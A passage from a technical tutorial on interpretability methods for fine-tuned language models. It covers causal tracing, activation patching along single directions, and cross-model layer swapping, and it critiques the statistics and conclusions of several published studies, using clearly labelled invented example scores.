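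Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient along the path from the corrupted value to the clean one. With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate in the example is 9.87. This takes ten backward passes instead of one, and the values in between may not occur for any real input.

Adding up the estimates for several components also ignores their interactions. If $F = ab$, with both activations at 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, the estimated effect of restoring either one alone is correctly 0, but restoring both raises $F$ by 1. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using gradients to choose candidates and real interventions to test them.

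### Does fine-tuning move a skill to higher layers?

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, a paper at the AAAI conference, used causal tracing to ask where fine-tuning puts a skill. (This is yet another Zhang group.) They traced Llama 2 7B and two models trained from it, MetaMath for mathematics and CodeLlama for programming, and also a version trained on commonsense questions. They added noise to randomly chosen tokens and then restored the clean hidden state $v_{t,l}$ at one token $t$ and one layer $l$. For a correct answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the effect of layer $l$ was

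$$\text{IE}_l = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ p(y_t \mid \text{noised input}, v_{t,l}) - p(y_t \mid \text{noised input}) \right]$$

Zhang, Xie and Zhang averaged each layer's patching effect over a dataset and normalised it across layers, so each layer's value is relative to the others. The effects were concentrated in the lower layers in Llama 2 and in higher layers in the fine-tuned models. They conclude that fine-tuning moves task knowledge to higher layers.

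Two separate traces don't support that conclusion, partly because a layer's share of the total effect can fall without its own effect falling. Suppose the lower and upper halves of the base model had effects of 0.08 and 0.02, or shares of 80% and 20%. If fine-tuning raised the upper half's effect to 0.08 and left the lower half's unchanged, each share would be 50%. A graph of the shares would seem to show knowledge moving up, even though the lower half's effect was the same as before.

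Measuring effects as changes in probability adds another distortion. Suppose that, in both models, restoring a lower layer adds 1 to the right token's logit and restoring an upper layer adds 3. If the token's probability in the noised run is 50%, the upper layer accounts for 66% of the combined gain in probability. If it is 1%, the upper layer accounts for 90%. Two models that respond differently to noise can therefore have different profiles even when restoring each layer has the same effect on the logit in both.

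The hidden state is also the whole residual stream at a token, so a large effect at layer 25 may come from any of the first 25 layers. If fine-tuning changed only layer 5, and that layer's signal then reached the last token through attention in layer 25 instead of layer 12, the trace would move up by 13 layers even though neither layer 12 nor layer 25 had changed. The two traces show that the models respond differently to noise and restoration. CodeLlama also shows an upward shift on commonsense questions, if one of the study's figure captions is accurate, which would suggest that the shift isn't specific to the skill trained.

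Zhang, Xie and Zhang tried to confirm their reading by training a few layers of the base model. Training the lowest two layers left accuracy on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, at 3.29%, while training the top two raised it to 13.42%. MMLU accuracy fell from 43.95% to 40.37% with the lowest two layers and to 43.85% with the top two. Like other restricted training, this shows only where a skill can be learned. The result also fits their account poorly, because they had traced the base model's mathematical knowledge to the lower layers, where training helped least. When they trained ordinary adapters in all layers, the size of the weight changes barely correlated with the traced locations.

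The proposed training method penalises changes to lower layers and reached 65.32% on GSM8K, compared with 60.58% for ordinary adapters. But the penalty followed a fixed schedule, strong in the first third of the layers and weak in the last third, so the method's success doesn't depend on the trace being right. To test the claimed shift, one could trace single-layer outputs with logit differences on problems that both models solve, report the raw effects, and then swap the layers between the models.

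### Tracing and editing

Using training results to check a trace assumes that the layer with the information is the best layer to change. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on individual facts in GPT-J. They traced each fact by restoring five feed-forward layers at a time, then overwrote it with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to a single feed-forward matrix. Contrary to the assumption, facts traced more strongly to layer 6 tended to be slightly harder to overwrite there, with a correlation of $-0.13$ between tracing strength and editing success. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

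One objection is that ROME rarely failed, which left little variation for the trace to predict. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The poor results at the last layer are probably also why the choice of layer alone explained almost all of the variance. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the trace never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The trace added only about 3 points even for the edit most like it, which makes the model give the right answer to a noised prompt.

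Hase and colleagues think that causal tracing does show where a representation carries a fact during a run, but that this is a different question from where an edit can change the answer. They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Sun and colleagues similarly distinguish moving activations, which shows where information takes effect, from moving weights, which shows its source. On either account, a trace can be right even if an edit fails, and successful training at a layer doesn't confirm a trace.

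### Patching a single direction

Researchers sometimes go further and look for one direction within a layer's activation that represents, say, whether Tom gained or lost apples. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, they change only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B)\,v$$

where $a_A$ comes from the run being copied and $a_B$ from the run being altered. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

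A case with two coordinates shows how. The first coordinate is 1 for gains and $-1$ for losses, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in both cases, but later layers would treat a 1 there as a gain. So $a_A = (1, 0)$ and $a_B = (-1, 0)$. Patching along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$a_{\text{patched}} = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The later layers now receive a 1 in the second coordinate and switch to the answer for a gain. The patch has copied a difference that doesn't affect the model's output into a coordinate that the model doesn't use for this purpose, so the direction only looks as if it represents the verb. Patching either coordinate alone would have had no effect.

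Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 Small by optimising for directions that change the answer when patched. One direction appeared to encode the order of the names in the Mary and John sentences, but it was in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit. ROME could therefore open a dormant route and overwrite a fact at a layer that doesn't store it, which would explain Hase and colleagues' result.

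Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that the next weight matrix ignores and patching along what remains. If the effect becomes much smaller, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this test to Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies its input $x$ by computing three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and multiplying them by the weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Only the third value carries the signal to the output, so $(0, 0, 1)$ is clearly the right direction. It is the sum of an ignored part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patched activations from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, the full direction gave an output of 5 and the remaining part gave only 1.8, so the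 correct direction would be counted as illusory.

Wu and colleagues' second objection concerns the evidence from GPT-2. In the feed-forward layers, the patches produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the logit difference fell, and it can fall a long way even when the answer rarely changes.

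The reply shows that the test is too strict, and it weakens the evidence that strong illusions occur in real models. The problem remains in the two-coordinate case, where the activation $(0, 1)$ never occurs in an ordinary run. Restoring the whole output of layer 14 carries less of this risk, because nobody has searched for a direction that works and the inserted output came from a real run of the model. A researcher who then searches for a direction inside layer 14 should test it on problems left out of the search and check whether the patched activations resemble any that the model produces without patching.

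## Patching between the two models, and how late layers depend on early ones

Activation patching within one model copies activations between runs on two inputs, so it misses anything fine-tuning added that is the same for both. Cross-model patching avoids this by running the base and fine-tuned models on identical text and copying activations from one run into the other. Copying from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to produce the gain, and copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary for it.

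Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used the method in *Fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms*, a study of how models keep track of objects. The models read sentences such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q" and had to name the contents of one box. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, compared with 82% for Goat-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on arithmetic.

Prakash and colleagues identified the attention heads that did this job in Llama-7B. The same heads did it in Goat-7B, where they reached 73% with the other heads neutralised, more than the whole base model scored. The researchers then copied the outputs of groups of these heads from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. They traced the improvement mainly to better handling of the correct object's position, and concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

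The shared heads are good evidence for that conclusion, but patching their outputs doesn't show which weights had to change.

### When patching is the same as joining two networks

One kind of cross-model patch corresponds exactly to exchanging weights between the models. Let $g$ be the part of the base model up to some boundary and $h$ the part after it, and let $g'$ and $h'$ be the corresponding parts of the fine-tuned model. For tokens $t$, the first part produces the residual stream at every position, $X = g(t)$, and the second part turns it into the output $h(X)$.

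The late layers receive nothing from the early ones except $X$. Their attention does read from earlier positions, but it computes what it reads from the stream at those positions. If the researcher replaces $X$ with the fine-tuned model's stream $g'(t)$ and lets the base model continue, the output is

$$h(g'(t))$$

Patching the fine-tuned model's stream into the base model at the boundary produces the output of a hybrid with fine-tuned early layers and base late layers. It therefore gives the same result as reverting the fine-tuned model's late layers, as long as the output head is the same in both cases.

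The equivalence holds only if the patch replaces the stream at every position, both models process the same tokens, and the late layers don't reuse attention values stored during an earlier run. When the model generates an answer, the researcher also has to repeat the patch for each new token. Replacing the stream at only one position, or replacing one layer's own output, doesn't correspond to any hybrid of whole layers.

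In the running example, whose scores are invented, inserting the fine-tuned model's stream after layer 21 into the base model gives 45%, the same score as reverting the late layers. Inserting the base model's stream into the fine-tuned model at the same point gives 48%, the same score as grafting the fine-tuned late layers onto the base model.

### The four-cell test

With one boundary and two models, there are four possible combinations of early and late layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, proposes running all four. In the running example, where "early" here includes the middle layers, the invented scores are:

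| | Base late layers | Fine-tuned late layers | Points added by the late changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base layers 1 to 21** | 40% | 48% | 8 |
| **Fine-tuned layers 1 to 21** | 45% | 70% | 25 |

Let $Y(E, L)$ be the score with early layers from model $E$ and late layers from model $L$, where $B$ is the base model and $F$ the fine-tuned one. The late changes add

$$\Delta_B = Y(B,F) - Y(B,B) = 48 - 40 = 8$$

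$$\Delta_F = Y(F,F) - Y(F,B) = 70 - 45 = 25$$

and the interaction is the difference between these effects:

$$I = \Delta_F - \Delta_B = 25 - 8 = 17$$

An interaction near zero means the late changes help about as much with either set of early layers. A positive interaction means they help more when the early layers have changed too, and a negative one means they help less, for example because the early changes have already produced part of the improvement.

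Zhou calls the interaction "upstream dependence", meaning that the late changes depend on the early ones. But the arithmetic is symmetrical, because the early changes add 5 points with base late layers and 22 with fine-tuned ones, a difference that is also 17 points. The test therefore can't show whether the late layers need something from the early ones or the early layers produce something that only the fine-tuned late layers can use.

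It also can't assign the 17 points to either part. Splitting them equally would credit the late layers with 16.5 points and the others with 13.5, but that division is a convention. Reporting $\Delta_B$ and $I$ separately, as Zhou recommends, is more informative.

The sign of the interaction depends on the starting model. For ablation, a positive interaction meant that removing two layers together did more damage than removing each alone did in total. Applying that formula to reverting gives $30 - 25 - 22 = -17$. With the same four scores, adding changes to the base model therefore gives an interaction of $+17$, and removing them from the fine-tuned model gives $-17$.

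The size of the interaction also depends on the score used. Suppose that for one problem the base model's logit difference is $-3$, and that the early and late changes each add 2 regardless of the other. The logit difference is then $-1$ with either change alone and $+1$ with both, so the interaction is zero. But only the model with both changes gets the problem right, so the interaction in accuracy is 1. Some of the 17 points could come from this threshold between wrong and right answers, and measuring logit differences as well would help to find out how much.

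An interaction is also noisier than a single score because it combines four scores. With 100 problems and independent errors, the standard error in the running example would be about 9.7 points, so an interaction of 17 points would not be significant. With 1,000 problems, the standard error would be about 3.1 points. Comparing the models item by item would probably reduce it further.

### Late changes that work without the early ones

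Zhou applied the test to public models, using a logit difference at one token as the score. Both models started from the same prompt and chose their most likely token at each step. At the first token where they disagreed, Zhou treated the fine-tuned model's choice as correct and the base model's as wrong, then computed the logit difference in all four combinations. The late layers began at about 60% of the depth, so in a 32-layer model they were the last 13.

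A large change in the late layers need not depend heavily on the early layers trained with it. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed its own. The interaction was $-0.15$, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The test shows that the late changes don't depend on the early ones, but it doesn't show that the early ones contribute little. If the early changes added 5 logits with either model's late layers, the interaction would still be near zero, yet most of the total change could come from the early layers. Zhou's conclusion that a large learned capability "sits in the late stack" therefore isn't established by this result. Comparing the two contributions would also require measuring the effect of the early changes.

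In models trained to follow instructions, by contrast, the late changes had a larger effect when the early layers were also instruction-tuned. Across five pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, the late changes added on average 0.76 logits after the base model's early layers and 2.44 after the instruction-tuned ones. The difference, called the interaction, averaged 1.68 logits and was positive in every pair.

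These late changes therefore had less than a third of their usual effect when the early layers came from the base model. Measuring the late layers only inside the instruction-tuned models would not have revealed this.

Exchanging the late layers changed the most likely token in 49% of cases after the base model's early layers and in 53% after the instruction-tuned model's. But it made the instruction-tuned model's token the most likely in only 22% of cases after the base early layers, compared with 51% after the tuned ones. With base early layers, more than half of the changes led to some other token. The late layers may have lacked information they needed, or the layers from the two models may have fitted together badly.

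The interaction grew across three training stages of Tulu, a public series of models trained from Llama 3.1 8B. On a mixed set of 1,400 prompts, it was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.73 after training on preferences and 2.20 after reinforcement learning. Each model includes the training of the earlier stages, so the increases don't isolate the effect of any one method. On the same prompts, OpenMath2's interaction was $-0.54$, with an interval that excluded zero, so even the sign of an interaction can depend on the test material.

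Further training doesn't always produce a large interaction. Zhou also trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary biomedical text, and the interaction was 0.02 on the mixed prompts and 0.28 on biomedical ones.

### The same answers, learned in two ways

Comparing the public models can't show what causes an interaction, because they differ in too many ways. Zhou therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B with adapters on short problems whose answers had to appear in one of four forms: plain text, text written backwards, or the standard data formats JSON and XML. One version named the form in an ordinary instruction, while the other used an invented code for it, such as "DAX". Both versions had the same problems, correct responses and number of training steps.

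Both versions learned the task almost perfectly, but their interactions, measured in logits, were very different:

| Base model | Training run | Ordinary instruction | Invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | -4.55 | -2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | -6.22 | -2.50 | 3.72 |
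| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | -3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

Using codes instead of instructions raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. All six differences are positive, but they vary a lot, and there are only three runs per model. The 95% interval for Qwen is 3.07 to 9.47.

Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already represent a familiar instruction, so the fine-tuned late layers can work from their output. A new code means nothing to the base model, so the fine-tuned early layers have to connect it with a form of answer before the late layers can use it. This explanation is plausible, and it makes the experiment a useful positive control, because the interaction increased when the early layers had something new to learn. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which rarely requires a model to learn arbitrary codes like the four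 used here.

With ordinary instructions, Llama's interaction was negative, meaning that the late changes helped much less after the fine-tuned early layers than after the base ones. Perhaps fine-tuning had taught much of the task to both the early and late layers, so that either set of changes could raise the right token alone. In two of the three Llama runs, codes made the interaction less negative but not positive, so it would be misleading to say that their late layers had come to depend on the early ones.

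The size of the effect also depends on the token used for comparison. Zhou changed the rule for choosing the wrong token before combining the results, because the first rule gave the same token for the two versions in only 2 of 468 cases. When Zhou scored the right token's logit alone, the difference was still 4.13 for Llama but fell to 2.15 for Qwen, with an interval starting at 0.06, just above zero.

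### How far the checks support the interaction

The interaction might arise simply because the two models use different coordinates for the same information. Zhou fitted a rotation to align their streams on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The average interaction for the five instruction-tuned pairs hardly changed, from 1.609 to 1.615, so a single rotation of the whole space doesn't explain it, though more complicated mismatches still could.

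The choice of boundary doesn't explain it either. Moving the boundary from 40% of the depth to just before the last layer gave positive interactions in all five pairs, though the average fell from 1.67 to 0.34. Using the base model's output head throughout, instead of the fine-tuned model's, changed the average only from 1.68 to 1.70.

The choice of token matters more, since the interaction at randomly chosen later disagreements was 56% as large as at the first disagreement. The published sizes therefore describe tokens on which the two models clearly differ, not typical tokens in an answer. In a separate test, Zhou supplied fixed continuations and found that the interaction persisted when the score covered several more tokens.

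None of this shows an interaction in the accuracy of whole answers. Zhou did test whether the selected token matters on GSM8K, by forcing one ordinary instruction-tuned model to use either its own token or the base model's where the two models disagreed. The instruction-tuned model then finished the answer, and was right 74.9% of the time with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's. But Zhou didn't let the hybrids write answers, which the running example requires.

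The hybrids also process combinations of states that neither model produces in normal use, and the paper is a single-author preprint. The recommendation to run the missing combination is sound even if the paper's results don't replicate, because it needs no training and only one more forward pass per input.

### Would a middle-layer claim pass the test?

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) used cross-model patching to argue that training on human preferences acts through a narrow band of middle layers. The models were Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and its instruction-tuned version. The test used 80 prompts, each with an answer that people had preferred and one they had rejected. The score was the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.

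Copying one layer's hidden states from the tuned model into the base model raised the score, mostly for layers in the middle of the network. Copying from the base model into the tuned model produced "minimal change". Chaudhury interprets this as information about alignment flowing one way, from the tuned model's middle layers into the base model's output.

The four-cell test suggests a different reading. Suppose the base model scores 0 and the tuned model 10, that inserting the tuned stream at layer 8 raises the base model to 6, and that inserting the base stream leaves the tuned model at 10 (all invented numbers). If the patches replace the whole stream at every position, the scores are:

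| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Base early layers** | 0 | 10 |
| **Tuned early layers** | 6 | 10 |

The changes to the late layers add 10 when the early layers come from the base model and 4 when they come from the tuned one, so the interaction is $4 - 10 = -6$. On these numbers, the tuned late layers produce the whole gain without any changes to the early ones. The state at layer 8 would be sufficient for part of the gain but necessary for none of it, which is hard to reconcile with a middle-layer bottleneck.

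This assumes that the patches covered every position. The paper doesn't specify this, and there is some reason to doubt it. Replacing the whole stream after the last layer should bring the base model almost to the tuned model's score, because only the final normalisation and output head remain. Yet Chaudhury found that the late layers had little effect. Either the patches replaced less than the whole stream, or the two models scored about the same. In the second case, the improvement from patching the middle layers would be larger than the difference between the models, and there would be no gain to locate.

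The supporting regression doesn't settle the question. It predicted the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, using a method that sets most coefficients to zero. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient. Chaudhury takes this as confirmation, but the coefficient was negative ($-0.18$), so larger differences at layer 8 went with smaller improvements. Supporting the claim would require the scores of both unpatched models and of both hybrids at each boundary.

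### Hybrids outside the range of their parents

Patching can have effects larger than the difference between the two models. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) joined early and late layers from successive training stages of the same models and asked the combined models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The score, $d'$, measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of text. It is 0 at chance and negative if the answers rank the texts in the wrong order.

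On 238 textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored 0.43. After supervised fine-tuning it scored $-0.04$. These are the four combinations with the boundary after layer 8:

| | Base upper layers | Fine-tuned upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Base layers 1 to 8** | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| **Fine-tuned layers 1 to 8** | -0.50 | -0.04 |

Putting the fine-tuned lower layers under the base upper layers lowered the score by 0.93, about twice the whole difference between the models. On these scores, the changes to the lower layers made the judgments worse and the changes to the upper layers made them somewhat better, whichever layers they were joined to. The fine-tuned model's score combines these opposing effects, so the recovery fraction of about 2 can't be read as the share of the change that the lower layers contain.

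The interaction is 0.30, but the hybrid scores have 95% intervals of roughly ±0.2, so it could easily be noise. Using a single boundary would also have been risky. The hybrid with only the first layer from the fine-tuned model scored 0.73, better than either parent, while the one with the first eight scored worse than both.

Poor fit between the layers could also push a hybrid outside the range of its parents. To check, Laubrock used the same models to judge whether factual statements were true, a task that fine-tuning had changed little. On this task, the hybrids stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range. Joining layers therefore doesn't disturb every judgment, but Laubrock notes that the control is incomplete. The models were far from chance on the factual statements but close to it on the summaries, where a small disturbance can more easily reorder the texts.

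Laubrock also patched the stream at chosen positions, which can show how a change travels through the network. One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The base version of OLMo 2 classified these poorly, even though a simple readout from its activations separated true from false perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved the answers.

In a sweep over layers, copying the fine-tuned model's states at only the statement's words into the base model transferred 82% of this improvement at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 on. Copying the states after the statement transferred 37% at layer 12 and 97% at layer 16. The useful difference seems to have moved from the statement to the place where the model answers. A researcher who patched only layer 16 might have concluded that fine-tuning hardly changed how the model represents the statement.

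These patches replace the whole stream, so 97% at layer 16 doesn't show that the change is in that layer's weights. Joining whole blocks of layers from the two models gave better evidence. A hybrid with its first 8 layers from the base model kept the full improvement, but one with its first 16 from the base model lost all of it. The changes needed for the improvement were therefore somewhere in layers 9 to 16.

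### Controls with random layers

Patches in many different places might each move one model most of the way towards the other. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this unusually thoroughly in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. (This is a different Gupta group from the one that measured compensation in GPT-2 XL.) They studied why models abandon a correct answer when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the final stage of reinforcement learning made the models more susceptible to such hints, meaning that a hint raised the probability of the wrong option by more.

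They ran the checkpoints from before and after that stage on the same prompts and swapped their attention patterns in six middle layers. An attention pattern records how much each position draws on every other, so the patch changes which positions a model takes information from, while its own weights still determine what information it takes. The swap closed 61% to 73% of the gap in susceptibility, in both directions and in both model families.

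Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the six chosen layers had to close more than twice as much of the gap as the strongest control set. Tulu failed this test because random sets that included layer 17 closed 63% to 74% of the gap, as much as the chosen layers did. Layer 17 contains a head that they had already linked to following hints.

They then drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each model family, leaving out the middle layers, layer 17 and the other layers with important heads. None closed as much as 30% of the gap in either direction, so exchanging attention patterns in just any six layers probably wouldn't have worked. But they chose the exclusions after seeing the first results, on the same test items, and the new controls only cover layers outside the mechanism they had identified. These controls therefore don't show that the six middle layers are the only place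 where the patch works.

The results for Tulu suggest why layer 17 worked too. In one direction, exchanging the middle layers alone closed 72% of the gap, exchanging layer 17 alone closed 68%, and exchanging both closed 88%. If the two effects had simply added, they would have closed 140%, so the interaction is $0.88 - 0.72 - 0.68 = -0.52$. Layer 17 probably passes on a difference that arises in the middle layers, so exchanging either one captures much of the same effect. However, these are percentages of a small gap. In a related test on these models, the gap was only about 0.06 in probability.

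Exchanging activations and exchanging weights again produced different results. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six important heads into an instruction-tuned Tulu model. The model then followed hints in 81% to 82% of cases, compared with 80% before. The two results don't conflict, because the weight exchange concerns an earlier stage of training than the attention exchange. But the weight exchange shows that a head can matter for a behaviour even if its query and output weights aren't responsible for how fine-tuning changed that behaviour.

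### Patching the part that was expected to matter

When researchers already have a good theory of how a model does a task, they can patch just the coordinates the theory picks out. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, did this for questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier work had found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the numbers in such problems as positions on circles, with one circle for each of several periods. A circle with period 10, for example, puts 3, 13 and 23 at the same point.

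The base model answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning with adapters raised this to 71.9% and made the circles visibly sharper. Todd and colleagues then trained another adapter with no information about the right answers, using only a penalty for departing from ideal circles at layer 18. This model scored 73.3%.

Sharper circles seem to explain little of the gain. Copying the coordinates of the trained circles from a fine-tuned model into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, a recovery fraction of about 0.03. Copying a random set of coordinates of the same size did no better. The result was the same whichever of the two fine-tuned models supplied the activations.

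Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement. The circles occupied 14 dimensions, so the number of copied directions doesn't explain the difference. Training on the circles must have changed something else that the model needed. Perhaps the base model had already computed a wrong sum by layer 18, so correcting its representation of the two numbers there was too late. The 16 directions could include the corrected sum because they capture the largest differences between the models.

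Those directions show that the useful difference is present in the stream at that point, but not what it represents. Choosing directions by their effects also risks finding a dormant pathway, though here they were chosen by the difference between real activations. A good next test would be to copy the circle for the sum separately from the circles for the two numbers, at several depths. If only copying the sum's circle produced the gain, the useful change would probably be in how the model combines the numbers, even though training had targeted the numbers themselves.

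## Checking a published claim step by step

A reviewer judging a claim about layers can save work by starting with the checks that take the least work, and the later tests make sense only if the earlier ones went well. Each step should have a possible result that would lead the researcher to withdraw or narrow the claim before going on.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is a good test case because it combines ablation, weight comparison, hybrid models and freezing. The researchers studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to find out what reinforcement learning adds after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that reinforcement learning refines the middle and late layers, and that these refinements are "both transferable (via merging) and necessary (via freezing)" for the gains.

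The researchers used three public training recipes, called OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1. Each has a model from before reinforcement learning (the supervised model) and one from after it (the RL model). The supervised model replaces the base model in the recovery fraction.

### Name the question

The first step is to decide which of the four questions about layers the claim answers and to write down a result that would refute the claim. If no result could refute it, the review can stop at this step.

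"Transferable" is a claim about sufficiency, which grafting can test. The evidence for "necessary" here comes from freezing, so that claim is about what training can achieve without changing those layers. Many readers will also take "necessary" to mean that the finished RL model depends on the changes, which only reverting them can test.

The scores also need careful checking. Li and colleagues measured reasoning as accuracy on mathematics problems without images. Their vision score counts questions the model answers correctly with the image but wrongly with a black image, so it can fall when the model gets better at guessing without the image. A third score, vision-to-reasoning alignment, counts mathematics questions the model solves both from the image and from a written description. This score can rise because the model got better at mathematics, even if it uses images no better than before.

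### Confirm the gain

The researcher should not take the claim past this step if the gain could easily be due to chance or disappears when the answers are regraded. The table gives the alignment and reasoning scores for every combination of early (first 10), middle (next 9) and late (last 9) layers. "OMR" stands for OpenMMReasoner and "RV" for ReVisual-R1.

| Layers from the RL model | Alignment, OMR | Alignment, MMR1 | Alignment, RV | Reasoning, OMR | Reasoning, MMR1 | Reasoning, RV |
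|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 55 | 46 | 56 | 78 | 60 | 81 |
| Early | 57 | 56 | 56 | 73 | **79** | 85 |
| Middle | 58 | 52 | 60 | 80 | 56 | 86 |
| Late | 58 | 50 | 58 | 73 | 64 | 84 |
| Early and middle | 63 | 50 | 58 | 78 | 64 | 84 |
| Early and late | 55 | 57 | 51 | 73 | 72 | 88 |
| Middle and late | 59 | 51 | 59 | 81 | 61 | 85 |
| All (RL model) | 61 | 54 | 59 | 78 | 62 | 88 |

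In OpenMMReasoner, the reasoning score is 78 both before and after reinforcement learning, so there is no gain to trace to particular layers. The score rises by 2 points in MMR1 and by 7 in ReVisual-R1.

Whether 7 points is a reliable gain depends on the number of test items, which Li and colleagues don't report. They took the reasoning problems from MATH-500. Using all 500 problems would give scores in steps of 0.2, but every reasoning score is a whole number, so they either used about 100 problems or rounded the scores. One sign of rounding is that they print a rise in the alignment scores from 55 to 58 as +4, though that may be a mistake.

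The standard error of a difference between two models is roughly 5 to 7 points with 100 items and 2 to 3 points with 500. The 7-point gain is therefore 1.4 standard errors with 100 items and 3.1 with 500. Alignment rose in all three recipes, by 6, 8 and 3 points, which is more encouraging. But with 100 items per recipe, even the average rise of 5.7 points would be only 1.4 standard errors.

A net gain of zero can also result from changes that cancel out. In OpenMMReasoner, the hybrid with trained middle and late layers scored 81, so perhaps the trained early layers undid a real benefit. Showing this would take many more test items, because the 3-point difference is well within the error. The claim about reasoning therefore passes this step in at most one recipe.

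### Pick candidates from the changes

Measurements of how much each layer changed are mainly useful for choosing which layers to test. They rule out the claim only if the named layers have identical weights in both models.

Li and colleagues found the largest weight changes in the middle layers after both reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning. In the middle and late layers, the changes from RL were concentrated in fewer directions than those from supervised fine-tuning. In all three recipes, the RL models also paid more attention to the image while reasoning, mainly in the middle and late layers. These findings are reasonable grounds for testing the middle and late layers first.

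However, their formula for the weight change subtracts the original base weights from the trained ones. If they applied it literally to the RL models, the result includes everything that supervised fine-tuning changed:

$$W_{\text{RL}} - W_{\text{base}} = (W_{\text{supervised}} - W_{\text{base}}) + (W_{\text{RL}} - W_{\text{supervised}})$$

Only the last term comes from reinforcement learning. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) separate the terms this way in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* when they move what a language model learned from reinforcement learning into a vision-language model.

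The ablation is even weaker evidence for this claim. Li and colleagues skipped each layer in turn and found that performance on mathematics fell most without the late layers. But they tested only the original model, before either stage of training, so the result can't show what reinforcement learning changed. They also limited answers to 128 tokens, which is short for a worked solution. If skipping a layer only made the model wordier, the limit could cut off the final answer and make that layer look essential.

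### Revert and graft

The next step is to swap the named layers between the base and fine-tuned models in both directions. If grafting the fine-tuned layers into the base model recovers little of the gain, the researcher should drop the claim that the changes to those layers are sufficient. If reverting those layers in the fine-tuned model leaves the gain in place, the researcher should drop the claim that the changes are necessary in that model. If equally large sets of other layers do just as well, the researcher can still say that the changes help, but not that the gain is specific to those layers.

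Li and colleagues emphasise the hybrid with trained middle and late layers, the only one that raised both alignment and reasoning in every recipe. Its scores rose by an average of 3.3 points over the six columns. But the hybrid with trained early and middle layers rose by an average of 3.5 points, and none of its scores fell. If each rise or fall were a coin toss, at least one of the six hybrids would improve in all six columns about 9% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because every hybrid in a column is compared with the same supervised model, and if that model got a low score by chance, all the hybrids would look better.

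MMR1 fits the claim least well. Taking only the early layers from the RL model raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, the largest rise in the table. This hybrid is also the RL model with its middle and late layers reverted, so removing the supposedly necessary changes raised the RL model's score from 62 to 79.

With 100 problems, a rise of 19 points is 3.0 standard errors, about the threshold for the best of 18 reasoning hybrids. With 500 problems, it is 6.7 standard errors. If chance can produce a rise of 19 points, it can easily produce the rises of 1 to 5 points that the conclusion is based on. If the 19-point rise is real, the conclusion is wrong for reasoning in this recipe.

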